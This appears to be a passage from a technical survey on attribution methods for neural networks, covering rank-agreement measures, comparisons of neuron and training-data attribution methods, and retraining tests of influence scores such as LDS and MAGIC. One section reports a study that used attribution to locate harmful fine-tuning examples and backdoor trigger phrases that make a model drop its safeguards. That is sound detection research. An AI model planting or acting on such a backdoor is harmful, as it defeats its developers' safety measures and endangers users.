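Arora, Acharya and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution. The method lacks the sum property, since adding the same number to every score leaves the masks unchanged, and under gradient descent the scores always add up to zero. It also lacks linearity. With only one neuron, the budget alone determines the mask, so the score stays at zero. They give more weight to the argument that their method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a method should. A researcher chooses a loss and trains the scores to find the ranking that minimises it.

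This is a good reply if the chosen loss matches the question. Falling outside the theorem's conditions means only that the proof of failure doesn't apply. The loss in Matryoshka Attribution rewards keeping the answer when most other neurons have their counterfactual values, which is a reasonable way to look for a small set of neurons that can produce a behaviour. But it doesn't show whether the model needs any one of those neurons. In the example, a and b rank above d, yet removing either a or b alone changes nothing.

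## How are rankings from different methods compared?

Two attribution methods rarely rank the same units in the same order. Knowing how closely they agree is often useful, because a fast method that reproduces a slow one's ranking can replace it. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) needed about five minutes to compute influence function scores for one test sentence from the top five layers of BERT. Using only the last layer took less than a hundredth of a second, and the two rankings were highly correlated. Agreement between methods doesn't imply that their rankings are correct, although some researchers treat it as a sign that they are.

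### Measures of agreement

Suppose one method ranks five documents in the order A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Documents A to E then have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 under the first method and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 under the second.

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. When there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a document's two ranks. The differences here are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 in size, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

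Kendall's correlation counts pairs of documents:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Five documents form ten pairs. The methods agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two (A and B, D and E), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both correlations run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Top-k overlap is the number of documents that both methods place in their top k, divided by k. Here the top-1 overlap is 0, the top-2 overlap is 1 and the top-4 overlap is 0.75. Some papers instead divide by the number of distinct documents across the two lists, a ratio known as intersection over union. Two lists of 50 that share 30 documents have an overlap of 0.6 by the first definition and 30/70, or 0.43, by the second.

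Rank-biased overlap (RBO) averages the top-d overlap over every depth d, giving less weight to greater depths:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over d of pᵈ⁻¹ × (top-d overlap)

The parameter p, which *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) calls the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. A small p puts most of the weight on the first few places. With p = 0.98, the top 50 places carry 86 percent of the weight, according to *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings* (2020). In the table, we count the overlap beyond the fifth place as 1, because by then both lists contain the same documents.

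| Measure | Value in the example | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.8 | Comparing complete rankings |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.6 | Choosing between documents two at a time |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | Showing a reader a single document |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | Removing or inspecting a fixed number of documents |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.48 | Reading a list from the top and soon stopping |
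| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.88 | Reading further down the list |

The choice of measure matters more for long lists. Suppose two methods rank 1,000 documents identically, except that the second swaps the first ten with the next ten. Spearman's correlation is 0.99999, but the top-10 overlap is 0. If the methods agree on the top ten but order the other 990 independently, the overlap is 1 and Spearman's correlation is about 0.03. A researcher who plans to delete the top ten documents therefore needs the overlap, while one who adds up scores to predict the effect of random subsets, as the linear datamodeling score does, needs agreement over the whole list.

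The correlations also require both rankings to contain the same items, so they don't apply directly to two top-50 lists that only partly overlap. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) prefers RBO to Kendall's correlation partly for this reason and partly because Kendall's correlation gives every rank equal importance. None of these measures can directly compare a list of documents with a list of neurons.

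The overlap between two lists should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of k items from N share k²/N items on average. That is about 3 for lists of 50 drawn from 768 neurons, but only about 0.005 for lists of 50 drawn from the 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Ties can also create false agreement. BM25 gives a score of zero to every document that shares no word with the query, and software that breaks ties by position in the file will put these documents in the same order for every query.

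### Agreement between influence scores

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two classification tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they used different methods to rank 500 training examples for each of 100 test examples, then averaged Spearman's correlation between the rankings over the test examples. Influence functions ranked the training examples much as plain gradient dot products did, so including the Hessian made little difference. Gradient cosine similarity agreed closely with a normalised influence function. Gradient methods correlated only modestly with hidden-state similarity.

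Later work on models that generate text found much less agreement. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families:

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw, normalised to unit length, adjusted for Adam, corrected with the Hessian |
| Internal states | Last token's hidden state, average hidden state, a summary of attention patterns |
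| Text embeddings | Two separate embedding models |
| Shared words | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity |

They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. Their version of BM25, unlike the usual one, represents each text by its BM25 scores against the training documents and compares these lists of scores, so two texts can count as similar because they share words with the same third document.

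Their first measure, which they call functional alignment, is the correlation between two methods' scores for the same query, averaged over queries. They compute it with Spearman's correlation, Kendall's correlation and rank-biased overlap (RBO).

The second, representational alignment, compares methods without using individual queries. Each method turns a document into a vector, such as its gradient or its hidden state. The dot products between all pairs of vectors form a table of similarities for each method. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two such tables after centring, so it is 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other. Schoenegger and Roth also used a local version that includes only each document's 25 nearest neighbours.

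The third measure tests whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. It uses 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query. A logistic regression, fitted on 80 percent of the pairs, makes the prediction from the difference between the first method's two scores. The measure is the regression's accuracy on the other 20 percent, where guessing would give 0.5.

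Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 0.65 only for pairs that combined a word-matching method with a text embedding. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. Within families, only the two embedding models had a clearly higher rank correlation. These patterns varied little with the dataset or the base model. Leaving either out of a statistical model of the agreement reduced the variance explained by less than 1.5 percentage points on every measure. One exception within a family was the accuracy between Adam-adjusted and Hessian-corrected gradients, which was 0.56 on general instructions, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other datasets.

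Some pairs of methods, such as gradient similarity and the Hessian-corrected method, had negligible rank correlations but high pairwise accuracy. That pair also had high representational alignment. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low rank correlation doesn't rule out substituting one method for another. They also suggest that pairwise agreement may explain why methods from different families have performed similarly on practical tasks.

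The regression's form helps explain the contrast. It has one weight and no intercept, so for any query it can predict only that the second method orders all pairs the same way as the first, or that it orders them all the opposite way. Kendall's correlation, τ, is also computed from pairs, and the regression's accuracy on a query is about (1 + |τ|)/2, ignoring ties and sampling noise. In the five-document example, τ is 0.6 and the accuracy is 0.8. If the second method's ranking were reversed for another query, τ would be −0.6 and the accuracy would still be 0.8, so the average correlation over the two queries would be 0 and the average accuracy 0.8.

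High accuracy with a negligible average correlation therefore suggests that two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in reverse on others. To substitute one method for the other, we would need to know which queries have reversed rankings. The regression learned this from 1,600 pairs per query that the second method had already ranked. Agreement on pairs also seems too weak to explain similar performance across families, since an accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a τ with an absolute value of only about 0.3.

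Another explanation is that different training examples can have similar effects. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested eight methods by removing the 500 of 6,920 training examples that each method ranked highest for a film review, then retraining the model. The probability of the model's original answer fell by an average of 0.43 to 0.54, depending on the method, compared with 0.02 after removing random examples. The eight methods included gradient and similarity methods, whose rankings correlated only modestly.

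Schoenegger and Roth also took selected documents and read the five that four of the methods each ranked closest. Even where each pair of methods overlapped most on each dataset, raw gradients and BM25 shared only one or two of their top five, while raw gradients and a text embedding shared two to four, despite negligible correlation over full rankings. BM25 often picked up repeated templates, such as instructions to adopt a persona. Gradients, hidden states and embeddings sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff. The two have little in common as texts, but both are fixed responses that the model has to learn. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a substitute from the same family as the method it replaces.

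### Agreement between neuron scores

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, scored each method by how well it agreed with the others. They wanted an alternative to a common test that trains a classifier on the chosen neurons to recognise a concept, such as a part of speech. With 100 neurons from BERT, the classifier was 95 to 98 percent accurate when four ranking methods chose the neurons, and 92 percent accurate when they were chosen at random.

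Their first score, AvgOverlap, takes the top s neurons from each method and averages the intersection over union with every other method:

AvgOverlap(m) = average over other methods j of |Sₘ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sₘ ∪ Sⱼ|

Here Sₘ is the set of the top s neurons from method m, regardless of their order. The second score, NeuronVote, compares a method's list with a consensus list built from the other methods. A neuron gets points for its place on each of the other methods' lists, with one more point for each place higher, and the neurons with the most points form the consensus list. NeuronVote is the intersection over union of the consensus list and the method's own.

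| Method | How it ranks neurons for a concept | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference in average activation between words with and without the concept | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | Weights of a linear classifier with both penalties below | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | Weights of a classifier with a penalty that sets many weights to zero | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | Weights of a classifier with a penalty that shrinks large weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
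| IoU | Overlap between words with high activation and words with the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | A classifier that assumes normally distributed activations | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | No information | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues compared how different methods rank neurons in BERT for parts of speech, averaging the overlap over three layers and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. They report that the best methods share more than 60 percent of their top neurons, but this describes the closest pairs. Probeless and LCA shared up to 66 percent, and LCA and Lasso up to 64 percent, while Probeless and IoU never shared more than 30 percent. Unlike most work on neuron attribution, the study treats the 768 coordinates of each layer's output as neurons, and the methods rank them by their association with a concept, not by their contribution to an output.

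Arora, Acharya and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether methods can find the parts of a model that matter, to compare Matryoshka Attribution with other methods of explaining outputs. Each attention head and each whole MLP block counted as one unit. Matryoshka Attribution ranked MLP blocks differently from the poorly performing gradient methods, but ranked attention heads similarly. Its rankings were also similar to those from stronger methods, such as ablating one unit at a time and learning masks. Reporting the two kinds of unit separately matters because GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and only 12 MLP blocks, so a correlation over all units would mostly reflect the heads. These results don't show whether the methods rank individual neurons inside a block similarly.

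Yao and colleagues provide that comparison for the neurons involved in subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open model with about 131,000 neurons. They mainly compared variants of RelP:

| Rankings compared | Shared in the top 50 | Shared in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| RelP with a zero baseline and with a second prompt | 50 | 944 |
| RelP for direct effects and for total effects | 42 | 356 |
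| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 | Not reported |

The sharp fall in overlap from the top 50 to the top 1,024 is therefore between two versions of one method. The total version includes a neuron's effects through later MLPs and the direct version does not, so their rankings should differ to some extent. Even 356 shared neurons is far more than the eight or fewer we would expect by chance.

This disagreement had little effect on the results of the causal tests. Together with the relevant attention heads, the 1,024 neurons from the direct ranking had a necessity of 98 percent and a sufficiency of 99 percent at the end of training. For the total ranking, both figures were 95 percent, although the two sets shared only about a third of their neurons. The 18 neurons in Yao and colleagues' final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both RelP rankings and under integrated gradients. The lists differ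 mostly in their lower ranks, where swapping one neuron for another seems to matter little.

### Why agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness

Two methods can produce similar rankings because they share a flaw. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each training example as a query and checked whether each method ranked that same example first. On the film reviews, gradient cosine similarity did so 95.9 percent of the time. Influence functions and gradient dot products, which produce very similar rankings, each did so only 0.01 percent of the time. A few training examples had such large gradients that both methods ranked them at the top for almost any query. Failing this check doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, because an identical example need not have the largest leave-one-out effect. But a ranking that barely changes with the query can't explain why the model gave one answer and not another.

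The same thing happens in the two-neuron example. Single-neuron ablation, activation times gradient, and single-neuron integrated gradients agree perfectly, but all miss the effect of removing both neurons.

Related methods share assumptions as well as errors. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* shows that existing gradient-based methods for training data attribution all approximate, in different ways, the effect of training the finished model further. We should therefore expect their rankings to agree somewhat, even if further training is a poor guide to what the model learned from its original data.

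Agreement between methods that work differently is more informative, but the methods can still share a limitation. Probeless compares average activations and LCA trains a classifier, so their overlap of up to 66 percent is unlikely to come from a quirk of either formula. However, both select neurons whose activations vary with a concept, and neither tests how changing those activations affects the output. Both could therefore select a neuron that reliably detects nouns even if no later part of the model uses it.

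A vote among methods also favors those that closely resemble others in the comparison. Suppose four near-identical methods choose the same ten wrong neurons and a fifth chooses ten correct ones. Under AvgOverlap, each of the four scores 0.75 and the correct method scores 0. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such a "lobby" can skew the result, and they recommend including many different methods and checking each pair. They also argue that their scores don't simply reward similar designs, since Probeless ranked first although it isn't a classifier. Still, three of their six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalties.

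They consider the worry that a new method might find entirely different neurons more theoretical than practical. Training data attribution gives some reason to doubt this, because whole families of methods disagree there. Four of Schoenegger and Roth's 12 methods use gradients and only two use text embeddings, so a vote among the methods would depend partly on how many of each kind Schoenegger and Roth included.

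## Do influence scores predict the effect of retraining?

An influence score predicts how a target quantity would change if the model were retrained without certain training examples. Researchers test this directly, on a small scale, by retraining the model without those examples and measuring the quantity. Their tests differ mainly in which examples they leave out.

### Leaving out one example

To compute a leave-one-out correlation, a researcher samples training examples, retrains the model once for each example with only that example removed, and correlates the changes in the target quantity with the influence scores. Removing one example has a small effect, which noise between training runs can easily hide.

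In their 2026 study of trajectory-based attribution, Deng and colleagues avoided this noise by repeating the original run exactly, except that they left one example out of a single training step. They tested 50 random training examples for each language model, measuring the effects on 256 test texts, and 200 examples for the image network. The table shows the average rank correlation between scores and measured effects.

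| Model and training data | Learning rate | Scores that follow AdamW | Scores that assume plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 or 1,024 blocks of Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| The same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 512 instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| The same | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Small image network, a tenth of the MNIST digits | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
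| The same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |

All of these models were trained with AdamW, and scores that follow its updates predicted the effect of retraining better in every case. For Llama and the image network, the learning rate made an even larger difference. The scores use a linear approximation of each update's effect, so larger updates cause larger errors, which build up over the remaining steps. In the image networks, the scores ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, but much less accurately near the start.

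Judging by the batch sizes, both language models trained for fewer than 100 steps. Pretraining takes many thousands, and the correlations would probably be lower there. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On the image networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the parameters, so they could help flag unreliable scores.

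A random sample of 50 examples is also a weak test of the top of a ranking, because on average it would contain only one of the ten most influential of Llama's 512 examples.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect that is easier to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random groups:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
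2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs.

Researchers usually repeat this for many queries and report the average.

Suppose four training examples have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, where a positive score means the example raises the output. We train four models, each on a different pair of these examples.

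| Subset | Predicted sum | Predicted rank | Retrained output | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The scores put the first two subsets in the wrong order. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

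### MAGIC and the exact derivative

The highest published LDS values come from MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which differentiates through the entire training run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data and compared the predicted losses with those of retrained models. On CIFAR-10 images, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, an open Google model that they fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the absolute losses accurately, whereas the other two methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

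This comparison favours MAGIC in one respect. Every retrained model started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order, so the test measured how one particular run would have changed. TRAK averages over several models to predict what happens in a typical run. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference in what the methods are designed to predict.

MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which rules out the method for most questions about large models.

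Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass through training can score a weighted mixture of queries as easily as a single query. Their method, SPELL, chooses a small number of mixtures, scores them exactly and uses the results to estimate the scores for individual queries. They tested it on 500 queries, retraining 300 models for each share of data removed. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 passages from a collection of simple stories, and trained an image network from scratch on 50,000 images.

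| Method | Backward trips | Language model, 1% removed | Language model, 5% removed | Image network, 1% removed | Image network, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC on every query | 500 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Exact scores for 100 queries, the rest estimated from them | 100 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

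The exact derivative predicts the effect of retraining almost perfectly for the fine-tuned language model, but less well for the image network, especially when 5 percent of the data is removed. Fine-tuning on a small dataset probably changes a model little enough for a linear prediction to hold. Ilyas and Engstrom likewise found that predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 percent. With a fifth of the backward passes, the best approximation loses almost half of the LDS on the language model.

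### Better Hessians

Influence functions need only the finished model, so they are far easier to apply than MAGIC. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that EK-FAC's scores had correlated only modestly with the results of retraining in earlier tests, even for models that had converged. They wanted to know how much of this shortfall came from EK-FAC's approximation of the Hessian.

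Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with the iterative approach that Koh and Liang used. Its first step gives the same answer as EK-FAC, and further steps correct it using curvature measured on batches of data. ASTRA needs hundreds of steps, whereas Koh and Liang's method can need thousands. Its LDS was about 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged the influence scores over several trained models. On a convolutional image network, averaging gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The same correction can replace EK-FAC inside SOURCE, the method that follows training in segments.

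Part of the improvement comes from directions in which the loss is nearly flat, and Wang and colleagues found that good scores depend on them. Stopping an iterative method early has the same effect as extra damping, which mostly suppresses these directions.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how each simplification of the Hessian affects the LDS. They used networks small enough for the full Hessian to be computed, trained on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 subsets containing half the data and trained 50 models on each, with different random seeds. The LDS generally fell with each simplification, from the full Hessian to the Gauss–Newton matrix, then to separate blocks for each layer, then to EK-FAC and then to K-FAC.

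| Simplification | Share of the total fall in LDS after 10 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian to Gauss–Newton matrix | 72% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton matrix to separate layers | 13% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | −2% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 39% |

After only ten epochs (passes through the training data), most of the loss in the scores' accuracy came from using the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, although this step accounted for less than 4 percent of the error in the Hessian. A small error in the matrix can therefore cause a large error in the scores. This could be a problem for language models, whose training also stops early. It affects every method that starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, including EK-FAC and ASTRA.

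But these percentages may not hold for transformers. Hong and colleagues tested only simple networks and, unlike most practical implementations, used no damping. Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC made the results considerably worse on the digits, while Sindlinger and colleagues found that it hardly changed the scores for GPT-2.

### What the LDS can miss

Noise limits the LDS that any method can reach when the retrained models use different random seeds. Averaging m models per subset divides the noise variance by m, so with 50 models the limit for Vary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would rise from 0.48 to 0.97. Fixing the seed, as in the MAGIC experiments, removes the limit, but the results then apply only to that seed. An LDS of 0.5 measured across seeds is therefore not comparable to one of 0.97 measured with a fixed seed.

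The LDS also assumes that effects add up. Suppose each of the two identical Warsaw documents is independently in half of the subsets, and either is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. The best additive scores give the documents equal weight, and their predictions have a correlation of only 0.82 with the outputs. With ten copies, the best possible correlation is 0.10. In such a case, a low LDS reflects the limits of additive scores, and a better estimator could not raise it.

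Removing only 1 percent of the data makes this problem harder to detect but does not solve it. The chance that both copies are missing from a subset is about 1 in 10,000, so a set of 300 retrained models would almost never include one trained without either copy. A method could therefore give both documents a score of zero and still have an LDS close to 1.

A method can have a high LDS even if its list of top results is useless. Chen and colleagues show that if effects add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual outputs over random subsets equals the correlation between estimated and true scores over all training examples. Suppose that ten of 10,000 examples have a true effect of 10, and the effects of the rest have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A method that scores the other 9,990 examples perfectly but gives the ten important ones a score of zero has a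 correlation of 0.95. A method that scores the ten perfectly and gives the rest zero has a correlation of only 0.30. The first method is better for predicting the effect of random deletions, but the second is better for finding out where an answer came from.

How a metric averages over queries can also affect which method looks best. Chen and colleagues built another method, MAGE, to reproduce the full table of exact scores as closely as possible. With 100 backward trips on the image network, MAGE had a much lower relative error than SPELL (0.16 compared with 0.78) but a worse LDS (0.34 compared with 0.45). The relative error depends mostly on queries with large influence scores, while the LDS gives every query equal weight.

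### Removing the top-ranked examples

We can test the top of a ranking by removing the k highest-scoring examples for a query, retraining, and measuring how much the target changes. Removing k random examples and retraining gives a baseline. This test measures the combined effect of the removed examples, so it can detect the effect of duplicates if the method ranks enough of them highly.

One successful removal doesn't show which method is best, however. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' film-review experiment, eight methods all passed this test, although they ranked the training examples differently. The result also depends on k, the number of examples removed. If ten documents contain a fact and a method finds nine of them, removing those nine may have no effect, because the model can still learn the fact from the tenth.

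The removal test can reveal influence that we would miss by searching for it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe concurrent work in which William Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly showed it, then removed the most influential of the rest. This lowered the model's accuracy more than removing a random set of equal size.

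### One further training step

Testing influence scores by removing examples requires at least one training run for each query and method. The tail-patch test, used by Chang and colleagues, instead takes a single extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measures how the probability of the query's answer changes.

Training a finished model further on the documents takes far less computation than retraining without them, but it doesn't test what an influence score is meant to estimate, which is how the model would have turned out if it had never seen those documents. Another training step on the page that taught the model a fact may have little effect once the model knows the fact, while a page it never saw in training could have a larger effect. The test also ignores how removing a document would have changed the rest of training.

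*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) used the tail-patch test as its main measure and then checked it by retraining. Unlike most methods, the paper's method, DABGO, trains on the query and measures the effect on the training texts. It makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the query more likely and the other to make it less likely. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

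They trained small models in the style of GPT-2 on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and on 2 million tokens of literary texts. In their version of the tail-patch test, the result is the change in the query's probability, in either direction, as a percentage of its original value. These are the averages for the top ten training texts:

| Method | Wikipedia | Literary texts |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 78% | 355% |
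| BM25 | 57% | 103% |
| Gecko embeddings | 30% | 216% |
| TrackStar | 9% | 56% |
| Random texts | 9% | 50% |

DABGO's advantage comes partly from the test itself, which measures nearly the same quantity that DABGO uses to rank documents. For small steps of plain gradient descent, training on the query changes the loss on a document by the same amount as training on the document changes the loss on the query, because both changes depend on the dot product of the two gradients. DABGO weights its steps and takes ten of them, so the match is only approximate. The test also counts changes in either direction, so documents that make the query less likely can raise a method's score. TrackStar did barely better than random selection in this test, but Berdoz and colleagues ran it without the correction estimated from queries.

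Retraining provides more independent evidence. For four generated passages, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training texts from the literary collection, at most 0.6 percent of it, and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the passages was consistently higher after removing the texts chosen by DABGO than after removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This supports DABGO, but a test with four passages and a training set of 2 million tokens is too small to establish that tail-patch results generally agree with retraining.

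### Training only on the top-ranked examples

We can also retrain the model on only the top-ranked examples. IAEval, an evaluation scheme that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2023, includes this as its test of sufficiency. If the retrained model behaves as the original did, those examples are enough to produce the behaviour.

Sufficiency tests and removal tests can give different results. Either of the two Warsaw documents is enough to teach the model the fact, but removing only one changes nothing. A set of documents can also be sufficient even if it had little effect in the original training, since any clear statement of a fact might teach it. The sufficiency test suits fine-tuning better than pretraining, because a model can't learn a language from ten documents.

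Deng and colleagues ran a related test of two ways to choose training data. The first scores examples over a completed run and retrains on the best ones, and the second chooses examples during training by their effects a few steps ahead. The second did as well or better in all four settings, which fits their finding that errors build up over long runs. On the digits, the best number of steps to look ahead rose from 5 to 25 as they lowered the learning rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴.

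In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also trained on top-ranked examples. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on examples of emotions, grammatical transformations and arithmetic. For every validation question they found the most influential training examples, combined these into a smaller training set, and fine-tuned again. On emotions and grammar, sets chosen by hidden-state similarity produced more accurate models than those chosen by influence functions. On arithmetic, every method's set worked about as well as the full data.

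### Li and colleagues' negative findings

Li and colleagues mostly used labels instead of retraining to test attribution methods. They checked how often a method's top-ranked example belonged to the group they expected to matter most, such as examples with the same emotion as the query. They compared hidden-state similarity with gradient dot products and two Hessian-based methods, LiSSA and DataInf. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

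| Task | Influence methods | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 among 40 | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 20 among 250 | 0.1–7% | 98% |
| Same emotion, five types | 27–33% | 89% |
| Same grammatical transformation, ten types | 14–39% | 100% |
| Same kind of arithmetic, ten types | 98–99% | 100% |
| Same backdoor phrase, one in use | 72–73% | 100% |
| Same backdoor phrase, five in use | 26–43% | 100% |

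A backdoor phrase is a phrase that makes the model drop its safeguards because harmful training examples contained it.

A shared label is weak evidence of influence. A sentence expressing anger may help a model recognise joy by showing the contrast, and a test of finding texts of the same type favours hidden-state similarity. The result for harmful examples is stronger evidence against the influence methods. Fine-tuning on the mixture of 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples made the model comply with 90 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the behaviour, but the influence methods ranked one of them first no more often than chance.

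One of the three explanations Li and colleagues give is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so that Hessian-based scores reduce to gradient dot products. LiSSA and the dot products did give very similar results in their experiments, but the argument holds only if the curvature is small compared with the damping. With damping of 0.1, the damped inverse Hessian weights a direction of curvature 10 by about 0.1, while the identity approximation weights it by 10. Stopping LiSSA too early could also explain the similarity, because Wang and colleagues found that early stopping causes damping.

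They also blame uncertain convergence, since the accuracy of the influence methods varied widely from one checkpoint to another while hidden-state similarity stayed accurate.

Their most fundamental objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. The models fine-tuned on harmful and on harmless data were 0.18 apart in parameter space, and their rates of compliance with harmful requests differed by 90 percentage points. The harmful and mixed models were almost as far apart, at 0.16, but their compliance rates differed by only half a percentage point. This is a good argument against using distance in parameter space to measure influence, but influence functions don't use that distance. They multiply the predicted change in parameters by the gradient of the target, so a large change that doesn't affect the target gets a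 score near zero.

Later results suggest that the failures came from approximation errors rather than from the definition of influence. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, also with LoRA, TRAK and EK-FAC failed again, but the exact derivative had an LDS of 0.97. So a score defined by small changes in each example's weight can predict how a fine-tuned language model will behave. This doesn't fully answer Li and colleagues, because a high LDS for random deletions doesn't guarantee that the score ranks the right examples first.

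The lack of normalisation may also explain some of the failure. The formulas that Li and colleagues tested don't divide by the length of the gradient, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that without this division, a few examples with very large gradients can rank first for almost any query. In one case from Li and colleagues, LiSSA and the dot product both traced advice on insider trading to an explanation of linear regression.

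### The largest check on pretraining

Almost all of these results come from fine-tuning or small networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but it compared the estimates with those of slower iterative methods and did not retrain models of that size.

Sindlinger and colleagues appear to have run the largest retraining check on pretraining so far. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical phenomena, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and used an automatic parser to find sentences that contained them. For each phenomenon, they trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences. For the test questions that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence scores could be used to find the removed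 sentences.

Filtering clearly lowered accuracy. At 5.6 billion tokens, the full model was 86 percent accurate on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative, while the filtered model was 54 percent accurate, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The exception was existential "there", which the larger models could still handle after filtering, in sentences like "There are few cars". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples.

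To isolate each phenomenon, each training sentence's score for the ungrammatical version of a test sentence was subtracted from its score for the correct version. K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on all four phenomena, and gradient similarity without a Hessian was generally the weakest. Removed sentences made up 86 percent of K-FAC's top ten for existential "there", about 50 percent for two of the other phenomena, and only 30 percent for "himself" and "herself". BM25 scored 100 percent on "himself" and "herself", probably because matching the pronoun is enough.

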